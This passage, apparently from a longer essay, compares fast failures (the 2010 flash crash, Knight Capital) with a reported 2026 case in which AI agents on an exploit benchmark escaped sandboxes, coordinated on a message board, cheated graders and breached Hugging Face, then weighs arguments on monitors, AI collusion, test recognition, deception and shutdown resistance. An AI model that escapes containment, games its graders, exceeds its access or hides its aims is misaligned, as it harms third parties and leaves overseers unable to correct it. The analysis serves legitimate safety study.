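After the market closed, the exchanges agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60% away from the 2:40 price. This covered more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities. Someone who had sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but someone who had sold one for $17 did not. Each trade took a fraction of a second, but people had several hours to correct the worst ones because the exchanges could undo them.

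Explaining the crash took much longer. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September. Even the final findings were incomplete. In 2015, American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with helping to cause the crash by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. He pleaded guilty to fraud and market manipulation the following year.

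Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that high-frequency traders made the crash worse but did not cause it. When the price was about to move, these traders tended to take the last contracts available at the old price, leaving slower traders with a worse one. The official report drew on an early version of this analysis, so it does not independently support it. All four researchers had also worked for the CFTC.

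### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. One morning in 2012, it lost more than $460 million on trades it made over 45 minutes. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) describes what went wrong, and Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying the findings.

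In late July, Knight had installed new software on the eight servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of them. The old software on that server still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Originally, the function stopped sending orders once a customer had received the right number of shares. Knight had since moved the part that kept count and had not tested how the function would behave without it. The new software used the same signal that had once turned on the old function.

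At 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, Knight's computers began sending staff automatic e-mails about an error involving the disused function. Staff received 97 of these e-mails before the opening, but they didn't normally read such messages, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began repeatedly sending orders for customers who already had all their shares. Senior staff noticed almost at once that an unusually large position was building up in one account, but that account collected trades from several sources, so they couldn't quickly tell where the trades were coming from.

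Knight had no procedure for this kind of emergency. Its technicians looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started sending repeated orders too.

Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes. By then, 212 customer orders had led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million on these positions. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches $12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, a group of investors saved the firm from bankruptcy, and it later merged with Getco, another trading firm.

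Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average, so speed clearly made the damage worse. But staff saw the problem as soon as the market opened and spent most of the 45 minutes trying to understand it. They could have disconnected the faulty system from the market without knowing what was wrong with it. This would have interrupted real customers' orders, since the system handled about 1% of all trading in American shares, but stopping after one minute would have limited the loss to roughly $10 million.

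Knight had also set a $2 million limit for the account but hadn't connected it to anything that could block orders. If the unwanted positions grew at a steady rate, they passed that limit within about a second.

### Crashes that last less than a second

Many sharp price movements end before anyone could interrupt them. In *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012, published in a journal in revised form in 2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues report finding 18,520 such movements in share prices from 2006 to 2011.

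*Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) explains that a crash counted only if the price went down at least ten times without going up and fell by at least 0.8%, all within 1.5 seconds. A spike was the same movement in the other direction. Johnson and his colleagues describe the total as more than one event per trading day, but six years contain only about 1,500 trading days, so the average was at least 12 a day across all the shares they studied.

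"Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology" reports that stock-price crashes shorter than 0.65 seconds and spikes shorter than 0.95 seconds were frequent. It interprets this as an abrupt change from a market in which people and machines trade together to one in which only machines trade. A person can press a button that quickly, but can't assess a price movement and enter an order.

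The count is weaker evidence for this change than it may appear. The researchers' definition included the 1.5-second limit, so they couldn't have found any slower events. A person can also start a very short crash. If someone places one very large order, the exchanges' computers may fill it at ten successively worse prices within milliseconds. Anton Golub and colleagues argued in 2012 that orders sent to several exchanges at once caused most of the brief crashes they examined.

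*Ultrafast Extreme Events* (2025) also considers human traders as a possible cause. Markets change, and findings from one period may not hold in another, so the paper compares events in 2007 and 2008 with events in 2014 and 2021, when machines did almost all the trading.

*Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* raises the possibility of many tiny crashes building up to a large one. Its evidence is that the volatility of share indices rose along with the running total of these events. But a running total can only go up, so it will rise along with anything that increased over the same years. The period also includes the 2008 financial crisis.

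Whatever causes these events, nobody can step in while one is under way, but most of them do little harm. For example, someone who sells a $50 share at the bottom of a 0.8% fall loses 40 cents.

### The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026

In 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It used a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym, including 198 that no model had ever solved. It ran the models as agents in sandboxes, environments meant to be isolated from the internet, and turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure their full abilities. Many agents tried to cheat by looking for solutions elsewhere. Some concluded that the solutions might be at Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets.

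OpenAI gives the following dates in its technical report on the incident, with times in UTC:

- **Around 26 May:** An internal team saw an agent using a shared internal system as a message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but those on call advised that they didn't need to stop the tests.
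- **5 July:** The shared system had failed under the agents' activity, and staff discovered that agents had gained control of it. They took it offline and began to close the gaps they had found.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the tests.
- **8 July:** Six minutes after midnight, agents reached the internet again.
- **11–13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face and copied private data and source code.
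- **16 July:** Hugging Face disclosed the attack.
- **19 July:** OpenAI received an alert at 12:03 about separate activity in its own network. Staff began stopping the tests at 17:37.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found passwords and other credentials from Hugging Face among files that its agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it blamed an autonomous AI agent but didn't know whose it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

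Parts of the attack were fast. The agents went from controlling one process on Hugging Face's computers to controlling several groups of machines in under 13 hours, on a Saturday and the following night. A security team that waited until Monday to respond would have been far too late to prevent this.

The agents' average pace was slower. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) reports 17,600 actions over the four and a half days of the attack, or about one every 22 seconds. Hugging Face later corrected the length of the attack, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, but even if it lasted only two days, the average would be about one action every ten seconds. A small team of people could work at that rate, although the agents may have been much faster at times.

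Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack without knowing who was behind it. They stopped it two days after detecting it, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*.

### Warnings that OpenAI missed

OpenAI's staff took five hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the tests after the alert on 19 July. But the attack on Hugging Face had been over for six days by then, so an instant reaction would not have prevented any of it. An earlier alert, on 27 June, came two weeks before the attack. Staff noticed the activity in time, investigated it and decided to let the tests continue.

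The warning signs included messages between agents, but in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still didn't know how important those messages were. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

The repair in early July failed for a different reason. Staff blocked the routes that the agents had been using, and the agents' first attempts to get out of the rebuilt system failed. But the agents found another route less than 47 hours after the system came back online, and no more than about a day after the tests resumed. They then started a new message board where they could read about each other's useful discoveries, so the repair could fail if staff missed a single route.

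Some of what looks like quick learning here, the kind that would make correction harder, happened earlier. The model behind most of the attack had trained while the first message board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded the use of such improvised channels, so the agents may have already learned to look for one.

The agents also were not deliberately hiding from people during most of this delay. OpenAI found that they sometimes tried to deceive the programs that graded their work, but found little evidence that they tried to evade human reviewers. A system that tried to hide from people could have gone unnoticed for longer.

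After the attack, OpenAI tested a system it already offered to customers, in which a second model reviews an agent's risky actions before they happen. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the records OpenAI checked, which could have led to much earlier detection. However, staff had let the tests continue after the monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June.

Much of the damage was repairable. Hugging Face replaced stolen credentials, and OpenAI rebuilt the systems that its agents had taken over. But nobody can undo the copying of private data, some of which passed through public web pages. Stopping the model took time. OpenAI reported by 23 July that it had shut down everything using that family of models, but it found and stopped another version on 29 July.

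Most of this timeline comes from OpenAI, which had an interest in how the incident looked. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside view, based on six days at OpenAI examining how the agents behaved. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. Greenblatt (2026) writes in his summary that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board, and that agents took only four hours to develop a way of cheating that worked across ExploitGym.

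Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, although the version of their report on Redwood's website gives 26 June as the start. Either way, the investigation did not cover the signs in May or OpenAI's response on 19 and 20 July, so OpenAI is the only source for much of what its staff knew and when.

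### Comparing the delays

A case in Australia took longer to discover. OpenAI's agents accessed a portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, at least six weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. By comparison, the whole attack on Hugging Face took place within a few days.

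The three better-documented cases also had warning signs well before the harm began. The table gives market times in New York.

| Case | Early sign | Harm began | Harm ended | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash (E-mini) | about 1 p.m. | 2:32 p.m. | 2:45 p.m. | automatic pause |
| Knight Capital | 8:01 a.m. | 9:30 a.m. | about 10:15 a.m. | Knight's staff |
| Hugging Face | late May | 11 July | 13 July | Hugging Face's staff |

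In both market cases, the first signs appeared about an hour and a half before the harm began. Knight's e-mails named the faulty function, so staff could have used them to find the problem before the market opened. Before the flash crash, trading pauses in individual shares and a shortage of buyers showed that the market was fragile, but nobody could have predicted from them that a crash would begin at 2:32.

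OpenAI had more than six weeks between the first sign and the attack. It was slow to respond at first because it did not recognise what the agents' activity meant, and later because it did not know that its own agents were behind an attack that another company had already made public. The Australian case involved a similar delay in discovery.

A faster reaction would have made almost no difference in any of these cases. If Knight's staff had reacted a quarter of a second sooner, they would have prevented about 370 of more than 4 million trades. By contrast, a person can't interrupt the brief crashes that Johnson and his colleagues counted.

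People spent most of the response time noticing a problem, understanding it and deciding what to do about it. Their use of that time is easier to criticise in hindsight. The people who received Knight's e-mails were used to ignoring such messages, and OpenAI's staff had to judge an alert from a test in which they expected agents to attack software. Understanding a problem takes time even when events are slow, and at Knight each extra minute was expensive.

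### What a few failures cannot show

These cases are well documented because something went badly wrong. When people stop a system in time, they seldom publish a report. Some interruptions by Claude Code's users, for example, must have prevented mistakes, but nobody writes a timeline for each one. Three failures in six attempts at correction would mean that people fail half the time, while three in 6,000 would mean that they fail once in 2,000. These cases alone don't show which rate is closer to the truth.

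There may also be similar failures that no company has discovered. OpenAI didn't know about the access to the Medicare portal for at least six weeks.

The cases also involve systems very different from the ones in Yudkowsky's argument. The trading programs had no plans and couldn't adapt when people tried to stop them. OpenAI's agents could adapt, but they were trying to get answers to a test, and Hugging Face's staff stopped them. The incidents can show where people lost time, but not how much time people would have to respond to a much more capable system that was trying to avoid correction.

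## Whether fast, quick-learning systems defeat human correction

People may still be able to rely on human correction even if advanced AI systems learn from little data and act faster than people can respond, and even if correction works only when it arrives before the harm is irreversible. People may be able to set things up so that nobody has to respond quickly, and some systems may need very little correction.

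The argument can succeed even if people usually correct AI systems in time. Correction that occasionally fails may still be too unreliable to depend on, just as a car would be if its brakes failed once in every hundred stops.

### Loss of control through speed

The version that Katja Grace and her colleagues published at AI Impacts in 2024 relies on speed alone. Their comparison with a car shows how this works. If a car travels at speed v, the driver takes time R to react and the brakes slow the car at a rate b, the car stops after a distance of

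vR + v²/2b.

People might slow AI systems down to leave time for correction, as a driver who can't react any faster can still drive more slowly. At 100 kilometres an hour, a driver who reacts in one second covers 28 metres before touching the brake, and hard braking at 7 metres per second squared adds another 55. Even brakes that stopped the car instantly couldn't save a pedestrian 20 metres ahead, because the car would reach the pedestrian before the driver reacted. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car needs only 28 metres in total to stop.

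AI Impacts also uses the example of Tetris, a video game in which blocks fall faster and faster. Players have less and less time for each move, so their moves get worse until they lose. This suggests that people could lose control gradually. They might go on approving an AI system's decisions for years while understanding less and less of them.

Grace and her colleagues distinguish four kinds of speed, which call for different kinds of correction. An off switch can stop an AI system whose actions go wrong, but it is little help if new AI systems arrive faster than researchers can study them, new weapons arrive faster than governments can agree on rules, or society changes faster than its laws.

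Some of the counterarguments Grace and her colleagues list concern humanity's survival. They write that predicting something as rare as the destruction of humanity should require strong evidence. They also doubt that deliberate steering has done much to keep civilisation alive, in which case people would lose less by giving it up. Neither point helps a company that needs to stop its own system from deleting a customer's records.

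They also find it unclear whether AI will speed up progress much more than other technologies have. This doubt is reasonable for new weapons or factories, which require slow experiments and construction, but not for what a single system can do on a computer.

Another counterargument is that speed alone does not make a system dangerous, so the reasoning would make people worry about many technologies and may not pick out the dangerous ones. A protective relay in a power grid, for example, disconnects a faulty line in a fraction of a second, before anyone can intervene. Nobody considers the relay a threat to human control, because engineers know what it does and it does nothing else.

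Grace and her colleagues also expect AI to help detect and respond to risks faster. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* adds that people can change how fast they are able to take part in events, by using AI themselves or by making some of their decisions before the problem starts.

### Deciding in advance

A correction that people begin after a problem starts can work only if the response time R is shorter than H, the time until the harm is irreversible. If people have already decided what a system may not do, a machine can enforce that decision without waiting for anyone to notice and understand the problem.

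The simplest method is to limit what the system can reach. An agent without access to a bank account can't empty it, however fast it thinks, unless it finds a way to get access.

People can also require approval only for irreversible actions. The 1,000 agents in the earlier example together took 200 actions a second. If 0.8% of those were irreversible, as Anthropic estimated for its own customers' agents, people would have to approve 1.6 actions a second. At 233 seconds per check, the average in the study of web-searching agents, the company would need about 370 people checking at any given time, compared with 4,700 for a check on each agent every ten steps. Those people would also make mistakes, as the participants in that study often did. Somebody would also have to work out which actions are irreversible, which isn't always obvious beforehand.

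Another option is to slow the system down. If each agent acted once a minute instead of every five seconds, the 1,000 agents would take 10,000 actions rather than 120,000 in the ten minutes before people stopped them. An automatic stop, like the one that halted futures trading for five seconds in 2010, can act much faster than any person. A company can also review each new version of a model before releasing it. The review can take weeks, however fast the model works, because the company controls when the model runs and what it can reach. But the review can't cover what the model later learns in context.

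This objection to the argument is strong because it shows that the premises count against correction that people begin after a problem starts, but not against correction in general. Yudkowsky's own qualifier, "barring intervention", allows for it.

### What safeguards cost

The usual reply is that safeguards take time and money, so companies under pressure from competitors will drop them. Suppose an AI system does an hour of a person's work in one minute and then waits four minutes for approval. It finishes in five minutes, which makes it 12 times as fast as the person instead of 60. A competitor whose system skips the approval is five times as fast.

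However, the system can start other tasks while it waits, so approvals delay each task much more than they reduce a company's total output. For most office work, the main cost of approvals is paying the people who check the work. The pressure to drop approvals is strongest where whoever acts first wins, as in trading or in the example of two armies with drones.

Companies also have their own reasons to keep some safeguards. Knight Capital's shareholders lost a lot of money because the company had no working limit on its orders. But a company has much less reason to pay for a safeguard when other people would suffer most of the harm.

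Yudkowsky argues on MIRI's list that one careful company can't make the world safe by restricting its own systems, because somebody else will build an unrestricted one. He expects that two years after one organisation is able to destroy the world with AI, five others will be able to as well.

A rule that applies to everyone removes the advantage of skipping a safeguard. When the exchange paused futures trading in 2010, no trader could get ahead by continuing, because the pause stopped everyone. A similar rule for AI would be harder to enforce, especially between countries. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center to study how to make AI systems do what people intend, replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agrees that stopping everyone from building powerful AI would be difficult, because governments have often failed to coordinate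 even when the stakes were clear. But governments would find it easier to agree on approvals or delays than on a ban.

This part of the dispute is about speed and who benefits from it. Competition is a good reason to expect many companies to use fewer safeguards than they should, but it doesn't show that safeguards can't work.

### Harms that nobody foresaw

Another weakness of automatic stops is that they react only to what their designers thought to measure. A spending limit, for example, won't stop an agent from publishing a private file.

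Limits can also fail because people misjudge how much time they have. Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (May 2026), on artificial superintelligence (ASI), uses the Maginot Line as one example. France built these fortifications before the Second World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they thought a German army would need at least three days to get through it, and more probably a week, which would give them time to bring up their own troops. The Germans got through faster than expected, and France fell. In the terms used here, the French plan for R depended on a wrong estimate of H.

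A forecast can fail even without an enemy like the Germans, who were looking for a weak point. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes an American hydrogen bomb test on Bikini Atoll in 1954. The designers expected six megatons and got 15, because they wrongly thought that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation. The United States had closed part of the ocean in advance, but fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat outside the closed area.

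Safeguards that don't depend on a list of dangers can protect people against unforeseen harm. A one-hour delay on everything an agent sends out would give people time to catch a leaked file as well as a fraudulent payment. But delaying everything slows the agent's work far more than delaying only payments, so competition creates the most pressure to weaken the safeguards that cover the most harms. For harms that no advance limit covers, people still have to notice and respond in time, and the comparison between R and H applies again.

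A system with bad aims also makes unforeseen harm more likely, because it may search for whatever its designers left out. OpenAI's agents found a new way onto the internet within two days after staff blocked the old ones. A slow system could do the same if people gave it enough time.

### AI systems as defenders

People could also reduce R by using AI to supervise AI. In the earlier example, the company took ten minutes to stop its agents and spent nine of them noticing and understanding the problem. If an AI monitor did each of those jobs in two seconds, and a person still took 50 seconds to decide and ten to stop the agents, the response would take 64 seconds. The agents would take 12,800 actions before they were stopped, instead of 120,000.

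But the person would have to decide based on the monitor's explanation. Checking that explanation could take the four minutes the monitor was supposed to save, so the company can either trust the monitor or give up much of the speed.

In *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that people may need one superintelligent AI to defend them against a superintelligent hacker, and another to supervise an assistant whose behaviour they can't understand. These defenders could prevent any single AI system from taking over the world, but all the systems, defenders included, might be able to take over if they worked together. People would then depend on the systems being unable or unwilling to coordinate.

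Yudkowsky expects capable AI systems to make deals with each other and leave people out. In his example, one system designs microscopic machines and another checks the designs. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants to fill it with paperclips. The designer could promise half the universe to any checker that approved its work. Christiano thinks this example overlooks how developers would set up such a check. They could train and select checkers for their skill at finding convincing faults in other systems' proposals, without relying on what the checkers want. His approach is plausible as long as people can still judge whether a fault is real.

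Christiano also argues that checking work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. This is clearly true when there is a definite standard, as in sudoku, where anyone can check a completed puzzle in a minute, but less true when the standard is incomplete. For example, the programmers who checked an agent's code failed to fix most of its hidden errors.

Yudkowsky thinks people couldn't check a much more capable system's plans even if they could read them. He writes that people in the thirteenth century could have studied a correct design for an air conditioner without understanding why it would cool the air. They could have found out whether it worked by building one and feeling the air, but that would have been a poor way to detect a side effect that took years to appear. Christiano himself acknowledges that some bad actions have no consequences people can recognise for many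 years, so extra time to check wouldn't help.

People don't have to rely only on defenders that think for themselves. Carlsmith also lists AI tools that don't pursue goals, ordinary technology that people can verify, and fields in which defence is easier than attack. Strong encryption, for instance, protects a file even from a fast thinker. Engineers can also test a fast device slowly, as when they spend months testing an airbag that inflates in a few hundredths of a second. They can trust those tests partly because a car crash happens the same way whether or not engineers are watching.

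Timing affects how well people can defend themselves even if AI systems never cooperate. Carlsmith imagines two unrelated systems escaping from laboratories and copying themselves onto computers in different countries. People may have dealt with the first escape if the second begins six months later, but they may lose control of both systems if the escapes happen within days of each other. A war or a natural disaster could cause several such attempts at once by giving each system a better chance of success, and one system's attempt could prompt others.

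In the same list of ten arguments, AI Impacts makes a more hopeful comparison between AI systems and companies. Companies are more competent than any individual, but people generally avoid being overpowered by them, partly because companies have to compete for customers. AI systems might have to compete for users too. However, companies are made up of people, who work at human speed and may refuse an order or report a crime. An AI system that can run thousands of copies of itself may need much less human cooperation.

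Despite these problems, Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* gives AI a central role in making AI safe, especially by automating safety research. Such plans need a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help but not yet far beyond people. A commenter on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* warns that progress could be gradual up to that level of capability and then jump past it, unless somebody interrupts the progress.

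AI defenders could respond faster than people, but the dispute about them depends mostly on their aims. A fast defender that does what people want can solve much of the problem of response time, but one with other aims would be one more system that people can't check.

### Fewer corrections for a quick learner

A system that learns from few examples should also need few corrections. Suppose a certain mistake has a 1% chance of causing irreversible harm each time a system makes it. If the system needs 100 corrections before it stops making the mistake, the chance of irreversible harm is about 63%. If it needs three, the chance is about 3%. Sample efficiency is therefore a safety advantage in a system that is trying to do what people want.

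The ability to learn from little data could also let a system learn when people are watching it. Suppose it initially treats a test and real work as equally likely. It then detects that every customer has an invented name from a standard list, which happens in 80% of tests but 5% of real work. This clue raises the odds of a test to 16 to 1. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise them to 256 to 1.

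Yudkowsky compares testing such a system to choosing a city's future dictator by seeing how a boy behaves when he knows people are watching. He also points out that lending a person ten dollars can't show whether to trust them with a billion, because a thief could easily see that ten dollars isn't worth the risk.

A company can make its tests more realistic, so that the system has fewer clues that it is being tested. It can also monitor some of the system's real work without telling it. A system that sees even a 5% chance of being watched may behave well if it has a lot to lose, but this stops working once it expects to gain more from misbehaving than it risks losing. Recognising a test does harm only if the system would behave differently outside it.

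A system can also learn what people want without wanting it. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky says that a superintelligence would certainly understand people, and that the problem is what it would prefer. On MIRI's list he explains why training may improve a system's knowledge more reliably than its aims. Training corrects false beliefs about the world because they lead to wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong aim can predict everything correctly, and training changes the aim only if it leads to behaviour that gets a low score. Christiano agrees that training is more likely to produce a good understanding of the world than a general habit of being nice.

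Suppose people rate 1,000 of a system's answers and mistakenly prefer a bad answer to a good one in 50 cases. A system that aims for high ratings will do better in those cases than one that aims to give good answers, so training will favour it. If people made no mistakes, both systems would get the same ratings, and nobody could tell from them which aim a system had. Similarly, a falling apple fits both Newton's theory and Einstein's. Learning faster from the ratings wouldn't help, whether or not they contained mistakes.

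Yudkowsky supports his pessimism with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who had many children, but people didn't adopt that as their aim, and they invented contraception when they could. Christiano thinks animal breeding is a better comparison, because developers can deliberately choose what to encourage. He expects that breeding people to be friendly and accept correction would work across the present range of human behaviour, though it might fail in beings far more capable than people. Training differs a lot from both evolution and breeding, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

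This exchange is partly about learning, because sample efficiency determines how soon a system understands a correction or recognises a test. How the system uses that knowledge depends on its aims.

### Warnings from weaker systems

People may also be able to learn from weaker systems before anyone builds one whose failure they wouldn't survive. Christiano and Yudkowsky agree that at some point people will have to get it right on the first try. Christiano accuses Yudkowsky of often treating this as if it meant people can't learn anything beforehand. But Yudkowsky grants in his list that people can learn from weaker systems, and he insists in his 2026 essay that the question is whether they will learn enough. One commenter on the essay said the disagreement must be about how much of what people learn carries over to more powerful systems, which the essay doesn't settle.

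Christiano gives several reasons to expect useful warning. Before any AI system can build molecular machines, people will have seen systems do things only slightly less impressive. If a system tried to hide its abilities, training would tend to remove that behaviour, because companies keep training their systems to do impressive things. Researchers can also study deception in weak systems. And by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, he expects it to also greatly speed up research on making AI safe.

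Yudkowsky had already answered some of this in his list. He argues that a system can't weigh up a real chance to overpower its creators until it has one, so researchers can test only an imitation of that choice on weaker systems. He also expects many problems to appear only in very capable systems, including that a system may start to behave well just to deceive the people in charge. If people know nothing else about the order in which problems appear, they should guess that about half will come after this one, when good behaviour is no longer good evidence that a system is safe. Christiano answers that people who don't solve deception won't survive to face the later problems, so anyone who does face them will be able to study them. This is a fair point about the order of the problems, but it makes everything depend on solving deception in time.

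Space travel has examples for both sides. In 1993 NASA lost the Mars Observer probe three days before it was due to enter orbit. According to Yudkowsky's essay, the best explanation is that leaked fuel vapours built up during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, knew the physics and could test equipment on Earth, but none of this reproduced the whole flight. Carlsmith's example is the Moon landing, which succeeded the first time because engineers had learned enough from safer missions. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface. Rehearsals like that are harder to arrange for an AI system that might recognise them.

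Carlsmith also warns against treating every first try as dangerous, because a failure can be permanent and still be very unlikely. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water gets only one try at avoiding deadly poison, but the water is almost certainly safe.

A failure can also be permanent without being fast or deliberate. In 1982 NASA sent a software update to its Viking 1 lander on Mars to protect an ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that more care on Earth could have prevented the mistake. That is probably true, but NASA still had no way to fix the mistake once it was made.

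Warnings help only if people act on them. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* argues that a useful warning has to come early enough for people to react, make a strong impression, and be sudden and unexpected. A system's behaviour may be too ambiguous at first, and *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a model able to provide convincing proof might already have caused a catastrophe. OpenAI's staff had such a warning before the attack on Hugging Face but let the tests continue.

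*Preparing for a warning shot* says that the old assumption that there would be no meaningful warning is weaker than it used to be, but that almost nobody is working out what to do with a warning. Christiano is not optimistic either. He thinks companies will probably be able to sell valuable AI products without solving the underlying problem, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. He thinks this makes the task much harder for institutions but doesn't add much to the scientific difficulty.

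In a 2021 passage quoted by AI Impacts, Carlsmith argues that if very capable systems follow soon after the first serious warning, researchers and governments will have little time to use what they learned. People need to understand the warning and change how they build AI before a system arrives whose failure they wouldn't survive. If that takes two years and such a system arrives in six months, the warning comes too late, even if each system works no faster than a person.

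Most of the disagreement is about how much people can learn from weak systems. Whether they can learn enough depends partly on whether the systems are hiding their aims.

### Sound aims and deception

If a system has sound aims, it needs little correction even if it is very fast. Suppose an AI system thinks a thousand times as fast as a person and wants to do what its operators want. Before an irreversible step, it asks them. If they take a minute to answer, the wait is like 17 hours for the system, but only a minute passes for the operators. When the system finds that it has made a mistake, it tells them and helps to undo it. If humanity in *That Alien Message* had shared the simulators' aims, its speed would not have threatened them.

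Such a system still needs some correction, because it can misunderstand an instruction or be wrong about the world. A thousand fast copies could repeat an honest mistake many times before any of them noticed. Knight Capital's software nearly bankrupted the firm without having any bad aims.

Developers may also find it hard to build a system that accepts correction. Yudkowsky argues that almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off. He and his colleagues at MIRI tried and failed to find a formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but wouldn't try to cause the shutdown itself. Christiano considers this failure weak evidence that the problem can't be solved, because so few people have worked on it.

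A slow system that deceives people can escape correction for years. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, began selling secrets to the Soviet Union in 1979, and the FBI didn't arrest him until 2001. At one point his superiors asked him to help find a spy who turned out to be Hanssen himself. He worked at human speed among professional investigators, who could have stopped him at any time if they had known what he was doing.

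If people inspect a system every month, and its deception leaves each inspection with only a 1% chance of revealing the problem, they will take more than eight years on average to find it. Making the system think more slowly wouldn't shorten that delay unless it also made the deception easier to detect.

We therefore can't infer from a system's speed or its ability to learn from little data how much correction it will need or whether it will try to avoid correction, because both depend on its aims. A system with bad aims can combine deception with speed by preparing in secret and then taking the last step too fast for people to respond. People would have plenty of time to stop it during the preparation, but no reason to try until that last step.
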